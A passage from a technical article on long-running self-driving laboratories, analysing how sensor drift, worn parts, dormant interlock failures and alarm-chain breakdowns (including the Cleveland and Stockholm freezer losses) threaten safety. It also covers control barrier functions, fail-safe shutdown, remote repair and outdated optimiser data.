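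Robertson and colleagues at Argonne measured how long charged battery chemicals survive in different solvents. Some of these chemicals react with air, which entered through the punctured seals when the team took samples with a syringe. A canopy filled with nitrogen slowed the leak but didn't stop it. They then divided the test into fresh batches spread over 50 days, with 500 injections in total. This gave accurate results, but they call it expensive and wasteful. In another set-up, air passed through the thin film over a sample plate and bleached the coloured solutions from the top down. The team also notes that the seals on quartz containers, which earlier studies used, can loosen over time and let solvent evaporate.

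Undetected air would probably lead to a false finding, since the software would attribute a decay caused by oxygen to the solvent. Other reagents become physically hazardous as they age, such as some ethers, which form explosive peroxides in storage. And if a laboratory relies on a chemical to stop a reaction that is getting too hot, a bottle that has lost half its strength will provide half the expected protection, although the log will record a full dose. Recalibrating the thermometers and pumps would not reveal any of these problems.

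### Why feedback control hides the error

A drifting sensor produces a slow slope in the data if it is used only for monitoring, but the slope disappears if the sensor also controls the equipment.

Suppose that a controller adjusts a heater until the reading equals the setpoint *S*, and that the sensor reads *d*(*t*) degrees too low, so *m* = *T* − *d*(*t*). When the sensor falls by half a degree, the controller detects a vessel that seems slightly cold and adds heat until *m* is back at *S*. The true temperature is then

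*T* = *S* + *d*(*t*).

The true value in the vessel has shifted by the full amount of the instrument's drift. The log contains a flat line at *S*, which looks like evidence of excellent control.

*Evaluation of a long-time temperature drift in a commercial Quantum Design MPMS* reports a similar effect in a magnetometer, an instrument that measures how strongly a sample responds to a magnetic field. The study used gadolinium oxide, whose magnetisation depends on temperature in a known way, as an independent thermometer. At a setting of 100 kelvin, the built-in sensor showed no drift, while the sample's temperature moved by about 0.3 kelvin. At 200 kelvin the deviation reached about 1 kelvin. The direction of the drift depended on whether the instrument had previously been hot or cold, and at 100 kelvin the sample settled after about three hours, so an ageing sensor was not the cause. Even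 so, the result shows that a sample's temperature can change while the sensor's reading stays steady, and that detecting the change took a second, independent measurement.

The one trace that feedback leaves is extra power use, because a hotter vessel loses more heat and the controller must replace it. In a room at 20 °C, a vessel at 145 °C loses about 4 per cent more heat than one at 140 °C, if the loss is proportional to the temperature difference. A control chart of the power, which plots it over time against its expected range, could reveal this increase, which the temperature log cannot show.

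### Ten weeks of margin

A laboratory might have a vessel that must never exceed a true temperature of 150 °C, for example because its contents start to decompose there. If the laboratory runs the vessel at a setpoint of 140 °C, it appears to have 10 °C to spare.

Some of that margin is already in use on the first day. The sensor may read up to 2 °C too low even after calibration, which leaves 8 °C. When the controller heats the vessel, the temperature overshoots the setpoint by up to 3 °C before it settles, which leaves 5 °C. If the sensor then falls a further 0.5 °C below the truth each week, the remaining margin lasts

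5 °C ÷ 0.5 °C per week = 10 weeks.

In the worst case, by the end of the tenth week the vessel is at 147 °C when the screen shows 140 °C. An overshoot to 143 °C on the screen takes the vessel to 150 °C. In the eleventh week, the same routine operation can cross the limit without any fault or unusual command.

An interlock won't help if it uses the same sensor. By the tenth week, an interlock set to trip at a reading of 150 °C would trip at a true temperature of 157 °C. An interlock with its own sensor is much better, though two sensors of the same type may have drifted in the same direction after ten weeks in the same vessel.

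The rate of 0.5 °C a week is a round number chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. It lies between the estimate for type N thermocouples at 650 °C and the measured average at 1200 °C, and a thermocouple kept at 140 °C should drift more slowly than at either temperature. Tucker and colleagues describe type K drift as a problem above 500 °C. At 140 °C, errors may be more likely to come from a corroded connector or a sensor that has slipped out of position than from the wires.

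The drift affects the scientific results well before the tenth week. If a 1 °C difference noticeably changes a reaction's yield, two weeks of this drift make old and new results incomparable. A laboratory therefore needs to calibrate more often for its data than for this safety limit. The reverse could be true if the yield hardly depends on temperature but the reaction mixture decomposes violently a few degrees above the setpoint.

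### Safe operating regions and corrected commands

*Safe-SDL*, the framework that listed long-term drift among its unsolved problems, enforces limits with a more sophisticated method than a single number. It starts from the operational design domain, a concept borrowed from standards for self-driving cars. In a laboratory, this is the set of conditions in which the designers have established that the system can operate safely. For a car, it might be dry motorways in daylight.

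*Safe-SDL* expresses this description mathematically. The state *x* lists everything relevant to safety, including temperatures, pressures, robot positions and the location of materials. Each requirement becomes a function *c*ᵢ(*x*) that must not exceed zero. For example, a maximum temperature of 150 °C becomes *T* − 150 ≤ 0. The framework defines a function *h*(*x*) that is positive inside the safe operating region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. If there are several limits, there are several such functions, and the laboratory is safe only where *h*(*x*) ≥ 0 for all of them.

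Knowing where the boundary lies isn't enough, because a vessel at 149 °C may be heating too fast to stop in time. The framework handles this with a control barrier function, which limits how quickly the system may approach the boundary. It describes the equipment as

d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*,

where *f*(*x*) is what happens without any command, such as heat loss or heat from a reaction, and *g*(*x*)*u* is the effect of the command *u*. The requirement, in a common form, is

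d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*(*x*),

where *γ* is a positive constant that the designers choose. As *h* shrinks, the permitted rate of approach shrinks with it, and at the boundary it is zero. A system that starts inside the safe region and always meets this requirement stays inside.

For the vessel, *h* = 150 − *T*, and the requirement becomes d*T*/d*t* ≤ *γ*(150 − *T*). With *γ* = 0.1 per minute, the vessel may heat by at most 1 °C a minute at 140 °C and 0.1 °C a minute at 149 °C. Suppose an AI agent requests heating at 3 °C a minute when the vessel is at 140 °C. The safety software finds the command closest to the request by minimising ‖*u* − *u*_AI‖² over all commands that meet the requirement, and so heats the vessel at 1 °C a minute. If the agent had requested 0.5 °C a minute, the command would have gone through unchanged.

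This design is attractive because the correction applies however inventive or mistaken the agent is. But it requires a safe command to exist. If a reaction releases heat faster than the cooling system can remove it, no correction will keep the vessel below 150 °C.

### The guarantee applies to the estimated state

The calculation above used the true temperature *T*, which no program has access to. The program has an estimate, which for a single thermocouple is simply the reading. If the sensor reads *e* degrees too low, the estimate is *T* − *e*, and the software enforces

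d*T*/d*t* ≤ *γ*(150 − (*T* − *e*)) = *γ*(150 + *e* − *T*).

If the temperature sensor reads *e* °C low, the software enforces a limit of 150 + *e* °C instead of the original 150 °C. For example, if the sensor reads 5 °C low, the software keeps the vessel below 155 °C.

*Safe-SDL* places the correction on dedicated hardware with verified firmware, so that a fault in the planning software can't disable it. Verification shows that the code computes the right correction for a given reading, but not that the reading is accurate. The framework's comparison with its digital twin would catch the drift in the ten-week example only if it included heater power, because the twin would predict 140 °C and the sensor would read 140 °C.

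*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) observes that most modified versions of control barrier functions assume that the controller knows the true state. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) drops this assumption. It builds a known bound on the estimation error into the safety condition, so that a command must be safe for every true state compatible with the measurement. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021), Cosner, Singletary and colleagues tested the approach on a Segway that estimated its position with a stereo camera. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) continues this work with machine learning.

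These methods were developed for robots, and applying them to a chemical reactor is an inference, though the mathematics doesn't depend on what the state describes. They also need someone to supply the error bound. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* shows that small errors leave the original safe region intact, but when errors are too large for its method, the system is only guaranteed to stay inside a larger region, much as the vessel above was only guaranteed to stay below 155 °C. An error bound that was correct on the first day of a long campaign can later become too small, even if the software doesn't change.

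### A margin that grows with time since calibration

The remedy is to let the bound grow. Let Δ*t* be the time since the last calibration, *b* the largest error just after calibration, and *r* the fastest drift that the laboratory expects. The error in the estimate *x̂* is then at most *b* + *r*Δ*t*. Let *L* be the most that *h* can change when the state changes by one unit. The true value of *h* can therefore be lower than the estimated one by at most *L* times the error:

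*h*(*x*) ≥ *h*(*x̂*) − *L*(*b* + *r*Δ*t*).

The laboratory wants the left side to be at least zero. It can be sure of this if

*h*(*x̂*) ≥ *L*(*b* + *r*Δ*t*).

Now let *h*_min be the smallest estimated value of *h* that occurs in normal operation, including overshoots. Solving for Δ*t* gives the longest safe interval between calibrations:

Δ*t*_max = (*h*_min/*L* − *b*)/*r*.

For the vessel, *h*_min is 150 − 143 = 7 °C, *L* is 1, *b* is 2 °C and *r* is 0.5 °C a week. The interval is (7 − 2)/0.5 = 10 weeks, as before. If *h*_min/*L* is smaller than *b*, the interval is negative and the laboratory can't guarantee safety even on the day of calibration.

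*L* matters when the limit is on one quantity and the sensor measures another. For example, a sealed vessel of water might have a pressure limit, with software calculating the pressure from the temperature. Near 150 °C, steam pressure rises by about 0.13 bar per °C, which is the value of *L*. If the sensor reads 5 °C low, the calculated pressure will be roughly 0.6 bar too low. Because steam pressure rises more steeply at higher temperatures, the same sensor error uses up more of the pressure margin in a hotter vessel.

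The choice of *r* makes the most difference, and the average drift is the wrong value to use. In the tests at 1200 °C, conventional type N thermocouples drifted by an average of 2.7 °C in 500 hours, with a standard deviation of 1.3 °C. At the average rate, a furnace with 5 °C of margin left could run for five and a half weeks. At two standard deviations above the average, or 5.3 °C in 500 hours, it could run for less than three weeks. These figures come from only six conventional sensors, so a laboratory's own calibration records would be a better basis.

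Better sensors can extend the interval. *Integrated self validating thermocouples with a reference temperature up to 1329 C* (Tucker, 2018) describes a thermocouple with a small ingot inside its sheath that melts at a known temperature, so the sensor can check itself in place. One of these thermocouples stayed within 2.5 °C of its initial reading for almost 9,500 hours, about 13 months. Checking in place also avoids the large errors caused by moving a used thermocouple to another furnace.

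The formula assumes steady drift. If the error instead follows a random walk with a standard deviation of *σ* after one week, the laboratory can replace *r*Δ*t* with 3*σ*√Δ*t*. With *σ* = 0.5 °C, the remaining 5 °C lasts about 11 weeks, and the chance that the error has used it up by then is about 0.3 per cent. Steps need a separate allowance; reserving 2 °C for one undetected step shortens the interval in the original example from ten weeks to six. No reasonable reserve would cover the 80 °C step that Morgan and Bentley saw, so the laboratory has to prevent or detect such steps.

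The software could lower the highest temperature it permits instead of stopping to recalibrate. In the example, the highest permitted setpoint would be 145 °C just after calibration and would fall by half a degree a week, reaching 140 °C after ten weeks. This keeps the true temperature constant if the sensor's reading is drifting down at the assumed rate, but if there is no drift, the vessel slowly cools, which is safe but changes the experiment. The approach delays recalibration but doesn't reveal whether the sensor is drifting.

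### A laboratory that measures its drift

Chawla, Puplampu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Materials Discovery through Cost-Aware Bayesian Optimization of Real-World Indentation Workflows*, describe an automated laboratory instrument that does adjust its behaviour to measured drift. A nanoindenter presses a hard tip into a surface and calculates hardness from the force and the area of contact. While it presses, small temperature changes and movements of the sample shift the depth reading. If the drift rate is *D*, a measurement that lasts for a time *t* gives

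measured depth = true depth + *Dt*.

This is a bias, so repeating the measurement under the same conditions doesn't average it away. The conventional remedy is to hold the tip for about 80 seconds after each indent, measure the drift and subtract it. The hold takes about half of the measurement time.

The hold is more useful for shallow indents. At a drift rate of 0.1 nanometres a second, which the team considers realistic, 30 seconds of loading adds 3 nanometres. This is negligible in an indent 3,000 nanometres deep, but in the 100-nanometre indents the team planned, it would be 3 per cent of the depth and about 6 per cent of the area, because the area grows with the square of the depth. The software therefore uses the last measured drift rate to calculate the error in the area. If the error is below 2 per cent, it holds for 5 seconds, and otherwise for 80. In a 100-nanometre indent, a 2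 per cent error in the area corresponds to only about 1 nanometre of drift.

The team tested the system on a four-metal film whose proportions varied across the surface. The system finished in about 12 hours, compared with 42 for a version that ignored how long it took to move between distant points. Much of the time saved came from shorter movements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the drift rule. In simulations, adapting the hold time cut the total time by up to about half when drift was low, and by less when it was high.

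Nothing in this experiment was dangerous, and the rule protects only the quality of the data. It still works much like the formula for the calibration interval. It estimates the error that drift has caused, compares that error with what the task can tolerate, and spends time on a correction only when necessary. The main difference is the choice of drift rate. Chawla and colleagues use the latest measurement, although they note that drift often comes from an external event, which could happen just after the software has chosen the short hold. With hardness data, the result would be a few bad points. For a reactor near its temperature limit, the rule would have to use the worst plausible rate instead, and more time would go to checks that turn out to have been unnecessary.

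## Worn parts, hidden failures and recovery

Recalibration can't fix a worn-through pump seal, which may drip solvent onto the bench until somebody replaces it. Parts also tend to fail suddenly, so a safety margin that shrinks at a known rate offers little protection. A laboratory that runs for weeks has to expect some failures and be set up so that they do no harm.

### From a worn part to a hazard

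Clogging can quickly lead to overpressure. When a liquid flows smoothly through a tube of radius *r*, the pressure needed to maintain a given flow is proportional to 1/*r*⁴. A deposit that narrows the whole tube by 10 per cent therefore raises the pressure by about half, and one that halves the radius raises it sixteenfold. A syringe pump delivers a fixed flow, so it pushes harder as the tube narrows, until its motor stalls, a pressure limit stops it or a fitting bursts. Without a pressure sensor, the log shows the correct flow until one of these happens.

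A leaking seal usually does damage slowly. A leak of one 0.05-millilitre drop a minute adds up to 72 millilitres a day, or more than 200 over a long weekend. That much ether is enough to make about 2.5 cubic metres of still air flammable. Ventilation would normally carry the vapour away, so a fire would probably require a fan to fail too.

Fouling can reduce cooling because deposits insulate the surface that removes heat. Suppose a reaction gives off 200 watts, the cooling water is at 20 °C, and the cooling coil removes 5 watts for every degree the vessel is warmer than the water. The vessel settles at 60 °C. If deposits reduce the coil's performance to 4 watts per degree, the vessel settles at 70 °C, or higher if the reaction speeds up and releases more heat. As with a drifting sensor, feedback control can hide the problem for weeks, in this case by opening the water valve further. The fouling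 would therefore show in the valve's position before it showed in the temperature log. Once the valve is fully open, the system can't provide extra cooling for an experiment that releases more heat.

Corrosion thins pipes and vessel walls until they leak. It can also seize moving parts, including the relief valve that should open when the pressure gets too high. A seized relief valve has no effect on normal operation, so it would not show up in the experimental data.

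How fast parts wear depends on how hard they are used, which the software partly determines in a self-driving laboratory. *Why Robotics Reliability Is the Next Great Challenge for Laboratory Operations* (Gaulin, 2026) summarises a report by HBK, which sells measuring and testing equipment. A centrifuge does much the same work every day and wears predictably, but the load on a robot changes when it moves from a 10-millilitre vial to a heavy tray of reagents. A service schedule based on running hours could therefore leave far too long between services for an arm that has spent a month lifting trays because the optimiser kept selecting experiments that needed them. The article gives no failure rates, and HBK has a commercial interest in the subject, but the mechanism is plausible.

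### How long thirty parts last

The failure rate *λ* is the probability per hour that a part which has worked so far will fail. If the rate is constant, the probability that the part still works after *t* hours is

*R*(*t*) = e^(−*λt*),

and the mean time between failures is 1/*λ*. A mean of 10,000 hours is about 14 months, but that doesn't mean a typical part lasts 14 months. Only 37 per cent of them do.

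Suppose a laboratory needs 30 such parts, including pumps, valves, motors and sensors, and stops if any one fails. If they fail independently, the probability that all 30 last *t* hours is e^(−30*t*/10,000). For a 30-day campaign, *t* is 720, so the probability is about 0.12.

| Length of run | One part survives | All 30 survive |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 99.96% | 98.8% |
| 7 days | 98% | 60% |
| 30 days | 93% | 12% |
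| 90 days | 81% | 0.15% |

The laboratory would stop about every two weeks on average. For a 90 per cent chance of completing 30 days, each part would need a mean time between failures of about 205,000 hours, or 23 years. Duplicating all 30 parts is more realistic and raises the chance from 12 to about 86 per cent, as long as the two parts in each pair fail independently and the system switches over correctly.

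The 10,000 hours are an assumption, because the published accounts of long campaigns describe faults but rarely count them. The constant rate also ignores ageing, which engineers often describe with the Weibull distribution,

*R*(*t*) = e^(−(*t*/*η*)^*β*),

where *η* sets the timescale and a *β* above 1 means that the failure rate rises with age. With *β* = 3 and the same mean life of 10,000 hours, 30 new parts would all survive a 30-day campaign with a probability of 99 per cent. If every part had already run for 8,000 hours, the probability would be 4 per cent. A new laboratory's flawless first month is therefore poor evidence about the same month a year later, unless somebody has replaced the worn parts in between.

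Most of these failures would only interrupt the work. The 12 per cent is the chance of a run without a breakdown, but the chance of a run without an accident should be much higher if the interlocks work.

### Interlocks that have already failed

A dormant failure is one that stays hidden until someone tests the part or needs it. A high-temperature cut-out can fail this way because it does nothing in normal operation. If its relay contacts weld together in March and nobody tests it, the failure may go unnoticed until a vessel overheats in August. A broken feed pump is easier to notice because the flow stops and the next measurement looks wrong.

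Safety engineers measure the risk by the average probability of failure on demand, where a demand is an occasion on which the interlock has to act. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, define it as the probability that the device is in a failed state, averaged over the time between tests. Let *λ* be the rate of dangerous failures that nothing reveals and *T* the interval between tests. The interlock certainly works just after a test. After *t* hours, the probability that it has failed is 1 − e^(−*λt*), which is close to *λt* when *λt* is small. The average is

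(1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *λt* d*t* = *λT*/2.

If the interlock fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, or once in about 11 years, the probability that it fails on demand is 10⁻⁵ × 168/2 ≈ 0.0008 with weekly tests, or about one demand in 1,200. With yearly tests, the probability is 10⁻⁵ × 8,760/2 ≈ 0.044, or about one demand in 23.

The timing of interlock tests matters as well as their number. At the same failure rate, the average probability that an interlock has failed unnoticed is 0.0036 during a 30-day campaign that starts just after a test, and about 0.08 during one in the last month before a yearly test. A laboratory that tests once a year can therefore reduce the risk during its longest campaign about twentyfold by testing just before it rather than just after.

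The formula assumes a constant failure rate, which is doubtful for a corroding valve, and a small value of *λT*. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* adds that the simple approximation assumes perfect tests and repairs. But a person may forget to reconnect the interlock after testing it. If this happens in one test out of 100 and the interlock stays disconnected until the next test, the probability of failure is at least 0.01 however often the laboratory tests, and the weekly figure of 0.0008 is far too low.

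Many tests also check only part of the device. A program may send a test signal to the interlock's electronics, for example, without checking that the valve closes. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime* gives a formula for this case:

average = ½*CλT* + ½(1 − *C*)*λT*_L.

Here *C* is the fraction of hidden failures that the test can find, and *T*_L is the life of the device, which matters because the other failures stay hidden until the device is replaced. With weekly tests that find 90 per cent of failures and a device life of five years, the average is about 0.023, 27 times as high as with a perfect weekly test. Testing every day would barely change the average, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from failures that the test can't find. A full test once a year would help far more.

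Chemical plants have standards for proof testing safety systems, but these standards apply to systems that must reduce a risk by more than a factor of ten. Wood, in *What is Good Practice for the Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems*, writes that there is very little guidance for systems that contribute to safety but fall below that level. Many laboratory interlocks probably belong to this group.

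### How often the software needs the interlock

An interlock with a failure probability of 0.044 is adequate if it has to act once in ten years, and much less so if it has to act every month. As long as demands are rare, the accident frequency is the demand rate *D* multiplied by the probability of failure on demand:

accidents per year = *D* × *λT*/2.

With yearly tests and one demand every ten years, this gives one accident in about 230 years.

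An optimiser may raise *D* without anyone intending it. The best yield is often close to a limit, where the reaction is hottest or most concentrated. The surrogate model is also uncertain about the edges of the permitted region until the laboratory tests them, and a rule such as expected improvement favours uncertain conditions. If the software stores an interrupted experiment as missing data, the model stays uncertain there and may propose nearly the same conditions again. No published campaign reports how often this happens, but a laboratory could find out by counting its interlock trips.

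If the search raises the rate to one demand a month, the formula gives an accident every two years, which is too pessimistic. The interlock breaks only once in 11 years on average, and each breakdown can cause at most one accident if somebody repairs it afterwards. The correct figure is about one accident in 12 years. Nearly every failure now leads to an accident, because a real emergency almost always comes before the yearly test.

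*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives a rule of thumb to prevent this. The demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be far below 1, so that tests reveal failures before real demands do. With monthly demands and yearly tests, the product is 12. Weekly tests reduce the product to 0.23 and the accident frequency to about one per century. The laboratory could also set the software's limit a few degrees below the interlock's, so that the search reaches the harmless limit first.

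### Checking robot commands before they run

Software can also reduce the demand on physical safety devices by blocking a bad command before anything moves. Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues describe such a program at the University of British Columbia in *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs*. They collected its rules from three months of recorded robot commands, existing experiment scripts and the laboratory's researchers. Eleven rules are general. For example, an arm may not enter a device whose door is closed, and a hotplate may not be set above its limit. Four others are specific to the laboratory, including one that requires a vial to have a stopper before it goes into the centrifuge.

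RABIT intercepts each command and checks whether the rules allow it in the laboratory's current state. If a simulator is available, RABIT also checks the arm's path for collisions. It then sends the command, queries the devices for their new state and compares that with the expected state. If the two differ, it stops the experiment and reports a malfunction.

To test RABIT, a collaborator inserted 16 errors into experiment scripts. It caught eight at first, 12 after the team improved it, and 13 with the simulator. It raised no false alarms, and the 12 included all six errors that could have broken expensive equipment. Wattoo and colleagues warn that these figures don't predict how it would perform in other laboratories.

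The errors were programming mistakes, but the ones RABIT missed suggest how wear could also go undetected. When the script left out the command to pick up a vial, the experiment continued without one because the gripper had no pressure sensor and no camera monitored the experiment. The same would happen if a gripper with worn pads dropped its vial. RABIT's check after each command could catch a jammed door if the door has a position sensor. But it would not flag an arm that had slowly moved out of alignment, because the arm's reported coordinates would still match the command.

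A program like this also depends on people trusting its alarms. A second laboratory that Wattoo and colleagues visited at the university had stopped using its safety sensors because they might malfunction or raise frequent false alarms.

### Two failed freezer systems

The best-documented failures of unattended laboratory equipment come from cold storage. Investigators have described two large ones, in Cleveland and Stockholm. Neither involved an AI system, but both show how an alarm system can fail to bring help.

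In March 2018, a storage tank at a Cleveland fertility clinic warmed up over a weekend. CBS News' *Fertility Clinic* reports that the system for refilling its liquid nitrogen had been faulty for weeks, so staff were filling the tank by hand until they could move the contents. Someone had turned off the remote alarm, and the hospital didn't know who or when. Becker's Hospital Review's *University Hospitals notifies 700 fertility patients about potential damage to eggs, embryos* reports that an alarm on the tank sounded, but nobody was in the building overnight. The tank held more than 4,000 eggs and embryos belonging to about 950 patients, and the hospital doubted that any were still viable.

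Monitoring on the two days before the failure had shown correct nitrogen levels, but the hospital later doubted those readings. If they were wrong, the automatic filling, the level monitoring and the remote alarm had all failed together. Faults accumulate when people leave the first one unrepaired, and a tank that needs constant attention may also produce alarms that somebody is tempted to switch off. A calculation that treats the three failures as independent ignores these links and would have made the combination look almost impossible.

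The Stockholm failure began with a drifting sensor. *Investigation into the Neo freezer malfunction* (Asplund and Håkansson, 2024) examined the failure for the Karolinska Institutet, a medical university. The freezer room had oxygen sensors because leaking nitrogen can suffocate people, and a low oxygen reading closed the valve on the main nitrogen tank. One sensor had drifted so far that nobody could calibrate it any more. On 22 December 2023 a technician replaced it, which set off the oxygen alarm and closed the valve. The technician told the building's service team that they could now reset the alarms, but the team didn't do so, and the valve stayed shut over Christmas.

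The service team received a text message at 12:36 that day but ignored it because of the maintenance work. At 21:33, after a refill failed, the system alerted the research groups that owned the freezers. Members of one group came the next morning, checked their own freezer, and reported the alarm through an electronic error system. Another group came on 24 December. The service team reset the valve on the evening of 27 December, more than five days after it had closed. By then 16 of the 19 freezers had warmed up, destroying an estimated 47,000 samples.

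Several earlier decisions had made this more likely. The service team had lowered the minimum nitrogen level in the freezers from 26 to 10 centimetres, which left less time before the freezers warmed up. Nobody had installed the separate temperature sensors that the original plans included. After sending one message, the freezers' main alarm could not send another until someone reset it by hand.

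In February 2022, a test of the oxygen alarm had already cut off the nitrogen in the same way, and researchers noticed the next day. The committee in charge of the building never discussed the incident. Asplund and Håkansson also found no procedure for an annual check of the whole alarm chain, and staff had got used to dismissing "false alarms".

Both systems only had to keep samples cold, but nobody was there to respond overnight in Cleveland, and an effective response took five days in Stockholm. A self-driving laboratory has more equipment, more routine alerts and often less time to respond. It also needs maintenance more often, and each visit is another chance to leave a valve closed or an alarm switched off.

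### Stopping safely

The usual response to a fault is to stop the experiment. Lab Manager, a trade magazine, describes a policy at Dow Chemical that unattended experiments should "fail safe", meaning they shut down automatically instead of overheating or building up pressure. It advises researchers to consider what would happen if the power, compressed air or cooling water failed, to clamp or wire cooling hoses in place, and to leave a phone number and instructions for shutting the experiment down.

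In a fail-safe design, the safe state needs no power or working software. When the current stops, one spring closes the reagent valve and another opens the cooling-water valve. A hardware timer switches off the heater unless it receives a signal from the control computer every few seconds, so the heater also shuts off if the program freezes.

The Stockholm valve shows why the safe state can be hard to choose. Closing it protected people in a room that might be filling with nitrogen, but the samples needed the nitrogen to keep flowing. The design rightly put people first, so the samples needed their own protection, such as enough nitrogen in each freezer to last until somebody could respond. A cell culture has the same problem because the cells die if the flow of oxygen and nutrients stops.

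Some chemical reactions are dangerous to stop. Suppose that a pump slowly adds a reagent to a heated vessel. If the stirrer fails, the reagent may collect in a layer without reacting. Restarting the stirrer then mixes everything at once and releases the heat in a burst. Even with good mixing, any reagent that has not yet reacted will go on releasing heat after the pump stops. If the cooling stops as well, the temperature rises by about

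Δ*T* = *qc*/*C*ᵥ,

where *c* is the concentration of unreacted reagent, *q* is the heat it releases per mole and *C*ᵥ is the heat capacity of a litre of the mixture. With 1 mole per litre, 100 kilojoules per mole and 2 kilojoules per litre per degree, the rise is 50 °C.

For the vessel in the earlier example, which runs at 140 °C and must stay below 150 °C, the unreacted reagent must therefore not exceed 0.2 moles per litre. If the temperature sensor reads 5 °C too low, the limit is 0.1 moles per litre. A laboratory that adds the reagent slowly enough to stay within this limit can stop at any moment. Otherwise, its shutdown sequence has to close the reagent valve first and keep the stirrer and cooling running on backup power until the reagent is used up. An emergency button that cuts all power would be unsuitable for this vessel.

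RABIT halts the experiment when it finds a problem, but Wattoo and colleagues note that this can leave a robot arm holding a volatile substance where somebody might bump into it. They suggest that the system move to a safe state in such cases instead.

### Calling for help and repairing from a distance

Alerting a person on call protects against a hazard only if they can respond before it develops. People had days to respond with the Stockholm freezers, but they may have only minutes with a runaway reaction, so an e-mail to someone half an hour away can't replace an automatic shutdown. Once the equipment is stable, a person can save the samples and restart the campaign.

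*Cleveland fertility clinic's 2018 loss of thousands of eggs, embryos*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that after the failure the hospital installed a remote alarm that alerts up to five people. If each person has an 80 per cent chance of responding and they act independently, the chance that nobody responds is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. In reality their failures are linked, because all five may be away for Christmas, each may assume that someone else has dealt with the alarm, or the alerts may all depend on the same transmitter. A month before the Stockholm failure, staff suspected that the modem had sent no text messages during a six-hour alarm, and the supplier found that the modem was unstable.

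An alert should therefore go to a named person responsible for the whole system, and repeat until that person acknowledges it. A good test of the alert starts at the sensor and ends when that person's phone rings, because a test of the alarm software alone would miss a faulty modem.

The person on call may still have to travel to the laboratory for something as minor as a dropped vial. In *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics*, Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia (2026) find that most laboratory robots still follow fixed scripts and have little ability to handle errors themselves. Remote control is an intermediate step, and students at the A-Lab already use it to attempt some repairs at night.

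Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, tested how well beginners could control a robot arm remotely. The team, mainly from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, gave them a 3D mouse with a knob that they could push, tilt and twist, and video from a camera on the arm's wrist. In "coupled" mode, the knob moved the arm's hand in three directions and rotated it about three axes. In "decoupled" mode, the knob controlled the three directions and one rotation, while separate keys controlled the other two rotations.

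Six men who had never used the equipment made 86 attempts to fix three simulated faults: a robot stopped halfway through moving a vial, a missing vial holder, and a dropped vial. They succeeded in 70.5 per cent of attempts with the coupled controls and 80.4 per cent with the decoupled ones. For the interrupted transfer, the success rate was 71 per cent with the coupled controls and 86 per cent with the decoupled ones, probably because an accidental tilt could jam the vial in its tight holder. Successful repairs took about 26 seconds less with the decoupled controls.

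With about 43 attempts per controller, a difference of ten percentage points could easily be due to chance. The time saving is better supported, although it also comes from only six people. For safety, the failures matter more than the difference between the controllers. Even with the better controls, about one attempt in five failed because the arm hit something, exceeded its force limit, overextended or left its permitted area. In a real laboratory, some of these failures would have made the original fault worse.

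Practice seems to help a lot. In a second experiment, eight operators steered the arm around obstacles to line up two markers. Fewer than half succeeded in their first two attempts, but all eight succeeded on the sixth. A laboratory that relies on remote repair should therefore let its on-call staff practise on harmless faults before they have to deal with a real spill.

Wu and colleagues also had an operator use the arm to clean up a simulated chemical spill, sort glassware and throw away sharp waste. They report this as a demonstration, without measurements, and acknowledge that all the faults they tested were simplified. The arm, camera and network connection worked throughout, whereas a real power cut or a broken gripper could leave the operator with nothing to control. An arm that can pick up a vial may also be unable to replace a worn seal inside a pump. Remote repair can lengthen the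 time between visits, but somebody still has to come in and change the parts.

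## When old data mislead the model that chooses experiments

Replacing a worn pump restores the flow, but the optimiser's data still include results obtained with the old pump, so the software plans new experiments partly from outdated evidence. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that assumes a fixed relation between recipe and outcome can get worse as instruments drift and reagents age. Wakabayashi and Otsuka list this kind of change among the open problems of Bayesian optimisation.

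### How a Gaussian process makes a prediction

The most common surrogate model in Bayesian optimisation is a Gaussian process. It starts from an average outcome and a typical spread, and assumes that similar recipes give similar outcomes. A function called the kernel sets how strongly the outcomes of two recipes are correlated. A common choice is

*k*(*x*, *x*′) = exp(−‖*x* − *x*′‖²/2*ℓ*²),

where ‖*x* − *x*′‖ is the distance between the recipes and *ℓ* is the length scale, the distance over which outcomes stay similar. The kernel is 1 for identical recipes and close to 0 for very different ones.

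Suppose yields average 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 points, and *ℓ* is 10 °C. A very precise measurement at 100 °C gave 70 per cent. For 110 °C the kernel is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, so the model predicts 50 + 0.61 × 20 ≈ 62 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10 × √(1 − 0.61²) ≈ 8 points. For 150 °C the kernel is almost zero, so the prediction returns to 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 points.

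Bogunovic, Scarlett and Cevher (2016), in *Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, give the formulas for any number of past results:

*μ*(*x*) = **k**ᵀ(**K** + *σ*²**I**)⁻¹**y**

*s*²(*x*) = *k*(*x*, *x*) − **k**ᵀ(**K** + *σ*²**I**)⁻¹**k**

The predicted outcome is *μ* and its standard deviation is *s*. The vector **y** lists the past results as deviations from the average. The vector **k** holds the kernel values between the new recipe and each past one, and the matrix **K** holds those between every pair of past recipes. *σ*² is the variance of the measurement noise, and **I** is the identity matrix.

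Neither formula includes dates, so the predictions would stay the same if the laboratory's records were reordered to put week ten before week one. The second formula also omits the results **y**, so the uncertainty depends on which recipes the laboratory has tried and how noisy its measurements are, not on whether the results agree with one another.

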